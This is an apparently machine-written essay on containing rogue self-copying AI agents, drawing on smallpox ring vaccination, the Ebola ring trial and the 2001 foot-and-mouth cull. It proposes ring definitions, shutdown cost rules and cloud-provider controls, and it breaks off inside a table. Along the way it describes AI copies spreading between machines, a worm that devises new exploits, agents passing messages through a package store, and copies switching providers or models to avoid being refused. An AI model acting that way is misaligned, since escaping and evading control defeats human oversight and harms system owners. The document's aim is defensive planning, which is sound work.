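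In December 1966 a missionary told the American doctor William Foege and his team about smallpox cases in a village in eastern Nigeria. The team was still waiting for most of its supplies, so it borrowed vehicles and vaccinated only people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, ended within three weeks. According to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the official history of the campaign, the team then set up weekly radio reports and sent vaccinators wherever cases appeared. By the end of June 1967, transmission seemed to have stopped in a region of 12 million people. The team had vaccinated 750,000 of them.

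The team also ran an ordinary mass campaign in the city of Abakaliki. A survey found that it had successfully vaccinated 88 per cent of the population, but an outbreak of 33 cases followed.

In 1968 most countries in the region adopted Foege's approach. Teams searched hardest in the months when smallpox was rarest, so that few chains of infection survived into the season when it spread fastest. Clinics in Nigeria had been reporting only about one case in twenty, so searchers took pictures of the rash to markets and schools and asked who had seen it. They isolated each patient they found, vaccinated every contact, and watched the contacts for fever. They also vaccinated the contacts' own contacts, in case they had missed someone. Western and central Africa had its last case in May 1970.

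India was harder, because reports from its clinics usually arrived too late. D. A. Henderson, who directed the WHO campaign, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that 130,000 health workers periodically searched village by village, and eventually house by house, for ten days at a time. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. According to Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*, the country's last patient developed a rash on 24 May 1975, little more than 18 months after the first search. The last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in October 1977.

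Smallpox suited this method unusually well. The rash was easy to recognise, and patients were rarely infectious before it appeared. By then, most were too ill to travel. One patient rarely infected more than three others, usually after long face-to-face contact, so contacts were easy to list. Vaccination could still prevent the illness within about three days of exposure. The virus also had no animal host from which it could spread back to people.

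### How much had mass vaccination already done?

It is hard to say how much ring vaccination contributed, because mass vaccination never stopped. By June 1968, before the strategy changed, teams in western and central Africa had vaccinated about 40 million people, roughly 35 per cent of the population. Reported smallpox cases for January to May had already fallen from 4,071 to 2,312 in a year. Teams vaccinated another 33 million people in 1969. Côte d'Ivoire had ended transmission in 1966 with mobile vaccination teams.

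But mass vaccination failed in other places, even with very high coverage. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons from smallpox for malaria, gives the example of Central Java. A 1969 survey there found that more than 95 per cent of people had been vaccinated, yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among unvaccinated people. Mali, by contrast, eliminated smallpox with barely 51 per cent vaccinated.

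Mass vaccination and ring vaccination probably helped each other. If a smallpox patient infects four people when nobody is immune, vaccinating half the population reduces that to two, and ring teams then have to prevent only slightly more than half of the remaining infections. Eastern Nigeria is the best evidence that rings can work without much help from mass vaccination, since few people away from the roads there were vaccinated after 1950.

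A later dispute is more relevant to AI. In 2002 Kaplan and colleagues modelled a terrorist attack with smallpox and concluded that mass vaccination would work better than ring vaccination. Lane objects that they assumed responders would find only half of all contacts, patients would spread the disease before they had symptoms, and isolation would not fully prevent transmission. He cites eight other modelling studies that used more realistic assumptions and favoured rings in almost every scenario. Lane is probably right about smallpox, but Kaplan's assumptions look reasonable for AI copies, so defenders shouldn't count on rings alone.

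### The Ebola trial in Guinea

In 2015 researchers tested a new Ebola vaccine in Guinea by vaccinating rings of people around new patients, a design inspired by the smallpox campaign. Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) report the final results in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. For each patient, a team listed the people who had lived with, visited or cared for the patient or prepared the body for burial. It then added neighbours and the households of the highest-risk contacts. A typical ring had about 80 people.

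The researchers randomly assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to vaccination 21 days later. They estimated efficacy only from illnesses that began at least ten days after the assignment, because the vaccine needs time to work and some people were already infected. Among those illnesses, 16 were in the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings and none were in the 2,119 people vaccinated in the immediate rings. The estimated efficacy was 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 69 to 100). The groups had almost the same number of cases in the first ten days, 20 and 21, so the vaccine came too late for people who were about to fall ill.

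Ring vaccination worked in Guinea even though responders were slow and missed many people. They took about ten days from a patient's first symptoms to set up a ring. Across the rings assigned to immediate vaccination, including 19 that the researchers added without randomising, only 52 per cent of members received the vaccine straight away. Yet no new cases appeared in these rings more than 21 days after vaccination, including among unvaccinated members.

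These results are less encouraging for defenders against rogue AI than they seem. The trial compared early with late vaccination, so it doesn't show that rings work better than vaccinating everyone. The epidemic was also already shrinking, and when R is near or below one, protecting half of a ring can be enough. The team drew no ring around 59 per cent of the cases during the trial, mostly in its first weeks, when staff were still in training.

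### Which machines are near a copy?

Smallpox teams could draw a ring on a map. *Smallpox* describes rings that included every village within 5 kilometres, with guards to keep patients indoors. But physical distance does little to limit where a computer program can spread.

Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues point out in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that a computer's neighbours depend on how the infection travels. They mapped four kinds of connection and got very different maps: computers that can reach each other over a network, computers that share an administrator, people in each other's address books, and people who exchange email. A worm called Nimda used at least two of these kinds of connection, so each infected machine had at least two sets of neighbours.

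Responders can define a ring around an AI copy as the machines that the copy contacted or had the means to enter. A second ring would contain the machines that could be entered from the first. Responders could use several kinds of evidence to list the machines in both rings.

| Kind of nearness | How to list the machines | How to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Record of contact | Network logs, the cloud provider's records | Inspect them, and wipe any with a copy |
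| Shared credentials | Passwords and keys stored on the infected machine | Change the passwords and keys |
| Same cloud account | The provider's list of the customer's servers | Inspect the servers, replace the account's keys |
| Same network | The organisation's inventory | Block connections between machines |
| Same unpatched software | A scan for the faulty version | Install the repair |

Records of contact are the most useful, because they can reduce hundreds of possible neighbours to a few likely ones. Responders can also use them to trace the copy back to the machine it came from. Unpatched software is a poor way to define a ring, since the same flaw may exist on millions of unrelated machines, but responders can use it to decide which neighbours to check first.

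Two machines can also be neighbours without communicating directly, as OpenAI's agents were when they left messages in the package store. *Diffusion on dynamic contact networks with indirect transmission links* (2019) simulated a disease that people can catch in a place an infected person has already left. Keeping outbreaks below 100 infections required vaccinating 80 per cent of each infected person's contacts.

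### One infected server and its 200 neighbours

Suppose a copy runs on a company server from which it could enter 200 other machines. As in the earlier example with an R of 5, it sets up a new copy every six days on average. Ordinary monitoring finds each copy after 12 days, and by then it has set up two others. If responders only shut down the copies that monitoring finds, R is 2 and the outbreak grows.

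Now suppose that whenever responders find a copy, they also check the machines around it, and do the same for each further copy they discover. The table shows how many of these machines they must check for the outbreak to shrink, assuming that new copies are equally likely to be on any neighbour and that a check always finds a copy if there is one.

| Time needed to check the neighbours | Share of new copies to find this way | Machines to check out of 200 |
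|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 160 |
| 1 day | 87% | 175 |
| 2 days | 95% | 191 |
| 3 days | Even 100% is not enough | – |

Delay matters so much because new copies keep reproducing while responders search. If the delay is longer than about two and a half days, even perfect tracing fails. With a three-day delay, R is still about 1.1 even when responders check every neighbour.

Good records would make the work much easier. If network logs showed that the server had connected to only 20 of the 200 machines, responders could check those 20 within hours. General protection would also help, as it did in Mali. If software repairs already blocked a quarter of the copies' attempts to spread, responders who took a day would need to find 66 per cent of new copies instead of 87 per cent.

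The work required depends on how early the response starts. Ten copies with separate neighbours would require up to 2,000 checks, and 10,000 copies up to two million. Porco, Holbrook and colleagues (2004), in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, limited the number of vaccinators in their model because earlier models had left out this constraint. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, found that ring vaccination can contain smallpox if doctors diagnose cases quickly, but that contained outbreaks vary widely in size and length. Responders should therefore expect some successful campaigns to look like failures for a while.

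### What would vaccinate a computer?

The nearest equivalent of a vaccine is a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw. Unlike smallpox vaccination, patching doesn't help once a copy has used the flaw to get in, so responders have to inspect each neighbouring machine as well as patch it. Changing passwords and keys shuts out a copy that has stolen them but not yet used them. Blocking downloads from public model libraries would stop copies that fetch their weights there, but not copies that send their own weights to the new machine.

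Organisations usually patch far too slowly for this purpose. A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, reported by the security news site CyberScoop, found that in 2025 they fully repaired only 26 per cent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median time for a full repair was 43 days. Kutscher adds that attackers now start using a flaw an estimated seven days before a patch exists, on average. A ring strategy is easier than these figures suggest, because a company has to repair only 200 machines quickly, but it still can't patch them until a patch exists.

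Patching is even less effective against a worm like the Toronto prototype, which devises a new attack for each target. The worm can also exploit flaws that its model didn't learn about in training. When Guan and colleagues tested it on three targets with flaws published after that training had ended, it used public information about those flaws to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Cutting the connections between machines would be safer, because it works whatever method the copy uses. Disease control has long used isolation too. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace one ancestor of ring vaccination to the English town of Leicester, which in 1877 introduced a system of prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine for smallpox. Lane cites the epidemiologist Mack's view that rich countries could probably have eliminated smallpox this way without any vaccine. The main drawback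 for computers is that responders would disconnect many machines that have no copy on them.

A milder option is to limit how fast a machine can make new connections, which Balthrop and colleagues call throttling. Nimda tried to infect about 400 new machines a second, while ordinary computers contact about one new web server a second at most. A limit of one per second would have slowed Nimda about 400-fold and barely affected anyone else. Throttling would do little against a copy that spends hours studying each target, because such a copy may make no more new connections than an office worker does.

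### Hubs and long jumps

In the example, every copy has 200 neighbours, but real networks often have hubs, a few machines with far more connections than the rest. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) showed that hubs can remove the threshold below which an infection dies out.

In their model, an infection crosses each connection at some rate, and machines recover at another. The spreading rate is the first divided by the second. Their equations imply that an infection persists if

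spreading rate > (average number of connections) / (average of the squared number of connections)

If each of 1,000 machines has four connections, the threshold is 4/16, or one quarter. If instead 990 machines have two connections each and ten hubs have 200 each, the average is still about four, but the threshold falls to about one hundredth. The formula squares the number of connections because a hub with 100 times as many connections is about 100 times as likely to catch the infection early on, and then passes it to 100 times as many machines.

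In a scale-free network, a few hubs have very many connections, and the largest hubs get bigger as the network grows. If the network is infinitely large, the average of the squared number of connections per machine is infinite and the epidemic threshold is zero, so any infection could persist, however slowly it spread.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also found that slow infections persist only at extremely low levels. In their example network, where machines have six connections on average, a spreading rate of 0.1 keeps about 7 per cent of machines infected, and a rate of 0.02 keeps about one in nine million infected. In a network of a million machines, that is less than one machine, so the infection would die out. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, accordingly says that large but finite networks do have a threshold, though a very small one. In practice,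 defenders could still calculate R from typical machines and get a figure safely below one while the hubs keep the outbreak going.

The obvious response is to start with the hubs, the machines with the most connections. *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks* reports that defenders who choose machines at random in a scale-free network have to protect at least 80 per cent of them to restore a useful epidemic threshold. Defenders who choose hubs can protect far fewer machines, but they have to know which machines are hubs, and the paper calls this extremely unrealistic for large networks that nobody runs centrally. A single company could do it, since it knows which servers handle its logins and software updates.

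Balthrop and colleagues are more sceptical, because many real networks are not scale-free. They calculated that stopping an email virus would require protecting about 10 per cent of users, starting with the best connected, if it spread through address books, but about 87 per cent if it spread through recent email traffic. They also warn that attackers could change how a virus spreads, which would also change which machines are hubs. An AI copy that chooses its own route could make such a change without a programmer.

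Long-range connections are a separate problem. Wong and Tai (2026), in *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, note that a few of them let malware cross a network quickly even if most machines connect only to their neighbours. Such connections are common between companies. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into software suppliers, stole keys and used them to enter customers' systems. Defenders who treated only the machines in a supplier's network would have missed all of those customers.

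Even a few long jumps would leave responders little margin for error. Suppose one new copy in ten lands outside any list that responders can draw up. In the example with 200 neighbours, a team that takes a day would have to find 97 per cent of the remaining copies. A team that takes two days could not stop the outbreak even if it found them all.

When smallpox made a long jump, teams telephoned or telegraphed warnings to health authorities in every place the patient had visited. A company that found a copy could warn every supplier and customer whose keys were on the infected machine. It would have to act much faster than OpenAI and Hugging Face, which connected their evidence in July 2026, more than a week after the attack began.

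## When is it right to shut down machines that may not be infected?

A team that needs three days to check the machines around each copy can fail to contain an outbreak even if it checks all of them. It could instead shut the neighbouring machines down at once and inspect them afterwards. The equivalent for animals is preemptive culling, killing herds that may be infected without waiting for confirmation. The British government did this on thousands of farms in 2001, and experts still disagree about whether it helped.

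### The 24-hour and 48-hour rules

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. Vets confirmed the first British case on 20 February 2001. According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), the virus had by then reached at least 57 farms, mainly through sheep, in which the disease is hard to recognise. The government banned all livestock movements on 23 February, but the virus probably reached another 62 farms in the three days before the ban.

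By mid-March the agriculture ministry's modellers thought that about two thirds of infected farms might be undetected at any time. University teams were also forecasting the epidemic. At Imperial College London, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson (2001), in *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain*, used case records to estimate how readily the disease was spreading between farms, then projected the epidemic under different policies. Keeling, Woolhouse and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic*, simulated each farm separately, with frequent short-range infections and occasional long-range ones.

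On 21 March epidemiologists warned of a worst case of about 1,000 new cases a day by mid-May. (Eight days later, with better data, the figure was 400.) Several teams found that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17 per cent chance of becoming infected later. On 23 March the government decided to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours of confirmation.

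From 27 March, when the targets took effect, teams met the first on 51 per cent of infected farms and the second on 45 per cent of neighbouring farms. About a seventh of the neighbouring farms on their lists were never culled.

Confirmed cases peaked on 30 March, and the last came on 30 September. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, count 2,026 infected farms and 8,570 where the government culled animals preemptively. Officials recorded more than four million animals killed to control the disease and another two million killed because the movement ban had left them without pasture or a market. The official database omits many newborn lambs and calves, and Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the total killed at about ten million. The epidemic cost the public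 sector over £3 billion and private businesses over £5 billion, with the largest losses in tourism.

### Had the epidemic already peaked?

Kitching and colleagues complain that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the policy. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, argue that the movement ban and traditional slaughter had controlled the spread seven days before the neighbour cull began. The daily count of confirmed cases didn't show this, because farms are infected well before anyone confirms it. When the ministry's epidemiologists estimated the date of each infection, they found that infections had peaked 11 days before confirmed cases did. That puts the peak at around 18 March, before the government had decided on the cull.

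In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*, Donaldson (2016) recalls that as a member of the government's science group he accepted the 24-hour rule but strongly opposed the 48-hour one. He objects that the Imperial model assumed the virus infected a whole herd at once and left out large differences between species in how much virus they give off.

The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, replied that the cull had distorted the infection curve. A farm might catch the virus on 25 March and be due to show symptoms on 30 March. If a team culls its animals on 28 March, nobody records the farm as infected, and the count for 25 March is one too low. A cull can therefore appear to reduce infections on days before it started.

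King was right about the direction of this bias, but it was probably too small to explain all of the early fall. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates as low as a few per cent for the share of preemptively culled farms that were infected. At 3 per cent, the cull would have hidden about 260 infected farms over the whole epidemic, compared with 2,026 recorded. Laboratories found the virus on 30 per cent of the neighbouring farms they tested, but they tested fewer than one in ten, and they often tested a farm because its animals looked ill.

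The modellers' better argument is that culling healthy herds also slows an epidemic by leaving the virus fewer farms to reach. Tildesley, Keeling and their colleagues simulated the epidemic again without the neighbour cull. On average, 13,145 farms lost their animals, compared with 10,598 in reality, and the epidemic lasted 346 days instead of 220. However, most simulations gave totals between about 9,500 and 16,200 farms, so a total of 10,598 would not have been surprising even without the cull.

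A comparison of two areas in Cumbria, the worst-hit county, favours the critics. Taylor, Honhold and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of foot and mouth disease associated with proximity in space*, found that where teams culled more of the neighbouring farms, a smaller share of farms caught the disease but a considerably larger share lost their animals. In over half of the Cumbrian cases they studied, they could not attribute the infection to a recently infected farm within 1.5 kilometres. The two areas may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive either. The neighbour cull probably prevented some infections, but whether it saved farms overall is much less certain.

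### How far out to go

Tildesley and colleagues also varied how easily the simulated virus spread and how far it travelled. When it spread poorly, the best policy was to cull only infected farms and their known contacts, because culling more farms added to the losses. Above a certain transmission rate, it was best to cull every neighbouring farm. When the virus both spread easily and travelled far, culling neighbours still helped, but less, because the virus often jumped past them.

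The effect of neighbour culling depended heavily on location. In Surrey, where farms are sparse, an average of 30 farms were lost in a simulated outbreak without neighbour culling and 32 with it. In Devon, neighbour culling reduced average losses from 1,029 farms to 469. Tildesley and colleagues conclude that culling too little is a far greater risk than culling too much. That follows if the unnecessary losses are a few farms in Surrey, but it wouldn't follow if containing a rogue AI meant shutting down hospitals unnecessarily.

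The best fixed radius for culling around each infected farm was 0.8 kilometres for the 2001 epidemic as a whole and 2 kilometres for an epidemic starting in Cumbria. The best radius also depends on how fast teams can cull. *The impact of surveillance and control on highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks*, a study of bird flu in Bangladesh, found that a radius of 1 to 3 kilometres was best in most districts when teams could cull few farms a day. With more capacity, the best radius rose to 8 to 10 kilometres in some districts. A small security team should likewise shut down only a small ring of machines around each infected one, so that it can finish quickly.

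Choosing which farms to cull by their risk of spreading infection may work better than choosing by distance. *Risk based culling for highly infectious diseases of livestock* simulated a policy of first culling the farms likely to infect the most others. This policy led to fewer infected farms, fewer culled farms and a shorter epidemic than ring culling, which culls the farms around an infected one.

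### A rule for a single machine

For computers, the choice can be written as a rule. Responders should shut down a suspect machine if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the machine is infected, H is the expected harm from onward spread that the shutdown would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the outage. Dividing C by H gives the break-even probability, above which a shutdown is worthwhile.

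The same rule clarifies the dispute over farms. Culling a neighbouring farm means losing one farm. If that farm has a 17 per cent chance of infection, culling it reduces the expected number of farms lost if an infected farm left alone would lead to more than about six losses, including its own. If the chance is 3 per cent, the threshold is about 33.

H covers only the spread that would happen before somebody could inspect the machine. If a technician can check a server tomorrow, shutting it down today prevents one day's copying. In the invented figures below, each new copy eventually does $50,000 of harm, including the harm its descendants do.

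| | Television box at home | Rented graphics processor | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
| New copies before an inspection | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm prevented if infected (H) | $25,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the outage (C) | $20 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Break-even probability | 0.08% | 2% | None |

The television box runs only part of a copy, but it may be months before anyone inspects it, and its owner loses little besides television. A one-in-a-thousand chance that it is infected is therefore enough to justify switching it off. Responders need at least a one-in-fifty chance to justify switching off the rented processor.

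With these figures, shutting down the hospital server to stop onward spread is never worthwhile, even if the server is certainly infected. If the copy might also harm patients, H must include that harm. But responders could leave the server running and block its connections outside the hospital. If that cost $1,000, it would be justified at a 2 per cent probability of infection. The foot-and-mouth epidemic also suggests that restricting movement early is very valuable. One of the government's academic advisers estimated that a national movement ban on the first day, instead of three days later, might have reduced the size of the epidemic by a third to a half.

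The harm per copy is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how the outbreak will develop. If the population doubles every five days and a software repair will stop it in 20 days, stopping one copy now means 16 fewer copies by then. If the repair takes 30 days, it means 64 fewer. Once R is below one, a copy may have only two or three descendants before its line dies out. Shutdowns are therefore most valuable early in an outbreak, when responders know least about which machines are infected.

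### The same alarm in two places

The probability p depends on both the detector's accuracy and where the alarm goes off. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of infected machines and 1 per cent of clean ones. In a ring of 200 machines, two of them infected, it flags about two infected machines and two clean ones, so each flagged machine has about an even chance of being infected. If responders run it on a million machines, 100 of them infected, it flags about 99 infected machines and 10,000 clean ones. The probability is then about 1 per cent, which is too low to justify shutting down a rented processor under the rule above.

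Vets had similar trouble in 2001, when three quarters of farmers' reports were false alarms. When vets were confident enough to diagnose the disease from symptoms, 78 per cent of the laboratory tests were positive. When they only suspected it and had the animals killed anyway, 16 per cent were positive. Some of the negative results were wrong, because an animal can carry the virus before a test detects it, but the difference is still large.

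### What a mass outage costs

The rule is applied to each machine separately, so it underestimates the harm of shutting down many at once. A hospital that loses one server can move the work to another, unless responders have shut that one down too.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from CrowdStrike, a security company, disrupted 8.5 million devices around the world, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). Yet it grounded planes and closed businesses. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest American companies and cost them $5.4 billion in total (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. A 2025 study found network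 disruptions at 759 hospitals, according to Healthcare Brew.

Dividing $5.4 billion by all 8.5 million devices gives about $635 each, which is too low because the $5.4 billion covers only losses at those 500 companies. If each copy does $50,000 of harm, a deliberate shutdown as costly as this one would have to prevent at least 108,000 copies to be worthwhile. No laboratory result so far suggests an outbreak anywhere near that size. Responders could reduce the cost by shutting machines down in stages and leaving one of each pair of backup servers running until they have checked the other.

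CrowdStrike's software was itself meant to protect the machines. Any system that can shut down millions of computers in an emergency could also do so by mistake, so its operators should test each command on a small group of machines first.

### Machines can come back

Pausing a computer, unlike slaughtering a herd, is reversible. Responders can pause a machine, make an image of it (a complete copy of its disk and, if possible, its working memory), inspect the image, and restart the machine if it is clean. The owner of a clean machine loses a few hours or days of use, so responders can justify a pause on much weaker evidence than a cull would require. They should make the image before switching off the power, because switching it off erases the working memory, which may hold stolen keys or the addresses of other infected machines.

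Restoring an infected machine is riskier. Owners normally wipe the disk and reload a backup, but a backup made after the copy arrived will contain the copy. Half of the intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for two weeks or more, so even a two-week-old backup may contain it. Using an older backup removes the copy but loses the owner's recent work, and may also bring back old passwords and the flaw that let the copy in. It is safer to reinstall the programs from their makers, restore only the data, and change every key before reconnecting.

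British farmers had a comparable problem in the previous large foot-and-mouth epidemic, in 1967 and 1968. The disease returned as they restocked farms that had been infected, which prolonged the outbreak. The ministry prevented this in 2001. Responders to a rogue AI outbreak could similarly guard against its return by reconnecting a few machines first and watching them before restoring the rest.

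### Who pays, and who reports

An owner who reports a copy may lose the use of that machine and the machines connected to it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Few owners would be insured for this loss. Gorelick (2024) reports estimates that the vast majority of the CrowdStrike losses were uninsured. Without compensation, a company that finds a copy has good reason to wipe the machine quietly. If it does, responders won't learn which other machines the copy reached.

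The British government's compensation scheme paid over £1.1 billion for slaughtered animals but had serious flaws. To speed up valuations, the government introduced standard rates mid-crisis and expected at least 70 per cent of farmers to accept them, but only 4 per cent did. The others hired valuers, who treated the standard rates as a minimum, and prices rose. Farmers convicted of moving animals illegally could still claim in full. Farmers banned from moving their healthy animals often received nothing, though many of them suffered more than farmers who lost their herds.

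Some farmers also resisted the cull. In Devon about a fifth of affected farmers asked officials to reconsider, and a few elsewhere refused entry until the ministry obtained a court order. Such delays undermine a policy that depends on finishing within 48 hours. From 26 April the government let vets spare cattle that had been well protected from infection.

Governments or cloud providers could avoid several of these problems by setting a daily payment before any outbreak. They could pay it in full to owners of clean machines, and to owners of infected ones who reported promptly and kept their logs. Owners who had hidden a copy would get nothing. The payment should be no higher than the usual cost of an outage, or some owners would profit from raising false alarms. Appeals would be easier than they were for farmers, because responders could pause a machine first and hear the owner's objections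 while they inspected it.

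## How much leverage do a few cloud providers give?

Responders usually need the owner's help to pause a machine, and a thousand suspect machines may have a thousand owners. Rented servers are easier to pause because a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet, can stop any customer's server within minutes. A few providers own most of the world's AI chips. If rogue copies could run only on those chips, responders would need the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies.

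### Who owns the chips?

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that 26 per cent went to Amazon, 19 per cent to Microsoft and 16 per cent to Google, and that no other company got more than 4 per cent. These figures include spending on work that doesn't need AI chips, such as running websites.

AI chips are in even fewer hands. Google has computing power equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also estimates that five American companies together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its estimates imply roughly this division:

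| Owner | Share of AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 46% |
| Chinese companies | 5% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 3% |
| Everyone else | 17% |

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the last row. Dozens of smaller cloud companies are probably the largest group in it. It also includes firms that buy chips for their own use, research organisations such as the US national laboratories, and projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. The table omits consumer devices because Epoch AI doesn't count gaming chips.

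Much ordinary computing also happens outside the cloud. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes an estimate that the cloud and companies' own machines each handled 36 per cent of all computing jobs in 2025. Cloud providers have no control over a copy that breaks into a company's own server.

Even for AI chips, concentrated ownership would not by itself keep a rogue population small. Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model from Palisade's trials, runs on two H100s, so 10,000 copies would need 20,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the world's total. The chips in the last row of the table could run 1.7 million copies. Concentration helps defenders only if the large owners find and remove copies quickly.

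### Checking who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers before serving them, as banks must. A customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and main owners, and the purpose of the work. The provider would check these against government registers, and a customer whose source of funding was unclear could lose access.

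Egan and Heim designed this mainly to reveal who is training the most powerful models, and to keep foreign militaries from renting chips they can't legally buy. But in a footnote they mention an AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more computing power, and say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. A copy could still deceive or pay a person to register a company for it, but that would slow it down, especially if it needed a new company for every account.

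The obstacle is the threshold at which the checks would start. Egan and Heim suggest setting it at the amount of computing used to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A copy that rents one A100 chip at $2 an hour would take more than 2,800 years to spend that much, and a thousand copies on a single account would take almost three years. Egan and Heim also deliberately leave out the computing used to run models, which is the only kind a rogue copy needs.

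A threshold low enough to catch single copies would apply to almost everyone who rents a powerful chip, and checks on that scale are expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim also describe how bank customers split their money into smaller amounts when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A rogue population might use many small accounts anyway, because each copy found its own server.

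The US government adopted part of the idea. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to do this in January 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wanted to extend the requirements to large American customers and have providers verify what customers were doing and act against violations.

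The Chip Security Act, a later proposal introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location after export. Its supporters mainly want to catch smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. In an outbreak, responders could use location data to work out which country's authorities to call. The data would not show what a chip was running, and it would not flag a copy on a hacked server in Virginia.

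### Noticing heavy use

Providers already record how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. Heim and colleagues think that providers could also use such data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one. Providers could not identify the model or its purpose without seeing the customer's code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see either. From the outside, a rogue copy therefore resembles any honest customer that runs an open-weight model.

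A sudden change in an account is easier to see, and it is the main sign that a copy is using somebody else's account. Identity checks don't catch this, because the account belongs to a real customer.

In March 2026, attackers stole a key, a kind of password for programs, that gave METR access to an AI company's models. METR is the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of model access. The same sum would have rented enough A100 chips to run roughly 600 to 1,200 copies of a smaller model for that period.

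METR (2026) explains why its staff didn't notice sooner. They often ran very large tests and were used to odd error messages. Not all of them could see on their dashboard that the model company was rejecting requests for exceeding its limits. The company had also given METR free access, so there was no bill to cause alarm and no way to cap spending on the key.

A smaller customer who monitored its usage would notice the change at once. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports that three developers in Mexico say someone used their stolen key to run up the larger bill in two days. If the spending was steady, a limit of ten times their usual monthly bill would have stopped it in about an hour. Such automatic limits would be among the cheapest defences against rogue copies, and providers could switch them on by default. They would protect small accounts much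 better than large ones, where a few extra copies might not raise the bill noticeably.

### Suspending accounts and warning others

Once a provider identifies a copy, it can suspend the account and stop everything running under it. Heim and colleagues give disabling a worm-like AI system as an example of how providers could enforce rules. Egan and Heim point out that this is more flexible than restricting chip sales, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

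Suspending an account at one provider does not stop copies running at another. The provider that found the copy could tell the others what payment details the copy used, what addresses it contacted and what its instructions said. The instructions may be the most useful, since thousands of honest users may have the same weights file but few would have the same instructions. Egan and Heim recommend that providers share information to catch customers who split their purchases among them. They warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and ask the government to publish guidance.

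A warning from another provider would prompt a company to look for a problem, but the company would still have to find it. METR had a similar experience in May 2026, when somebody tipped it off that hackers were targeting it. It turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. A few days later, staff restored one without noticing a flaw that could expose unpublished data. An outside researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it.

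### Refusing to run the model

Cloud providers have the most power over agents that rent a model from them. A company that rents out servers normally sees only how busy they are, but a model provider receives the agent's instructions and plans as text and can search for the same instructions in other requests. It can then block all the matching agents at once, even those on servers in countries where hosting companies ignore complaints.

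The agents could switch to another model provider, so refusing them service works best if providers warn each other. They could also switch to an open-weight model without losing much ability. In May 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the agents rented an open-weight model from a cloud company, that company could refuse them too. To escape refusal altogether, they would have to run the model themselves, which would require a powerful chip and so make it much harder for them to spread.

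How much each measure helps therefore depends on what is spreading.

| Measure | Model with its weights | Agent files and a rented model | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Make new accounts harder to open | The same, for servers and for model access | No help, since the agents have real owners |
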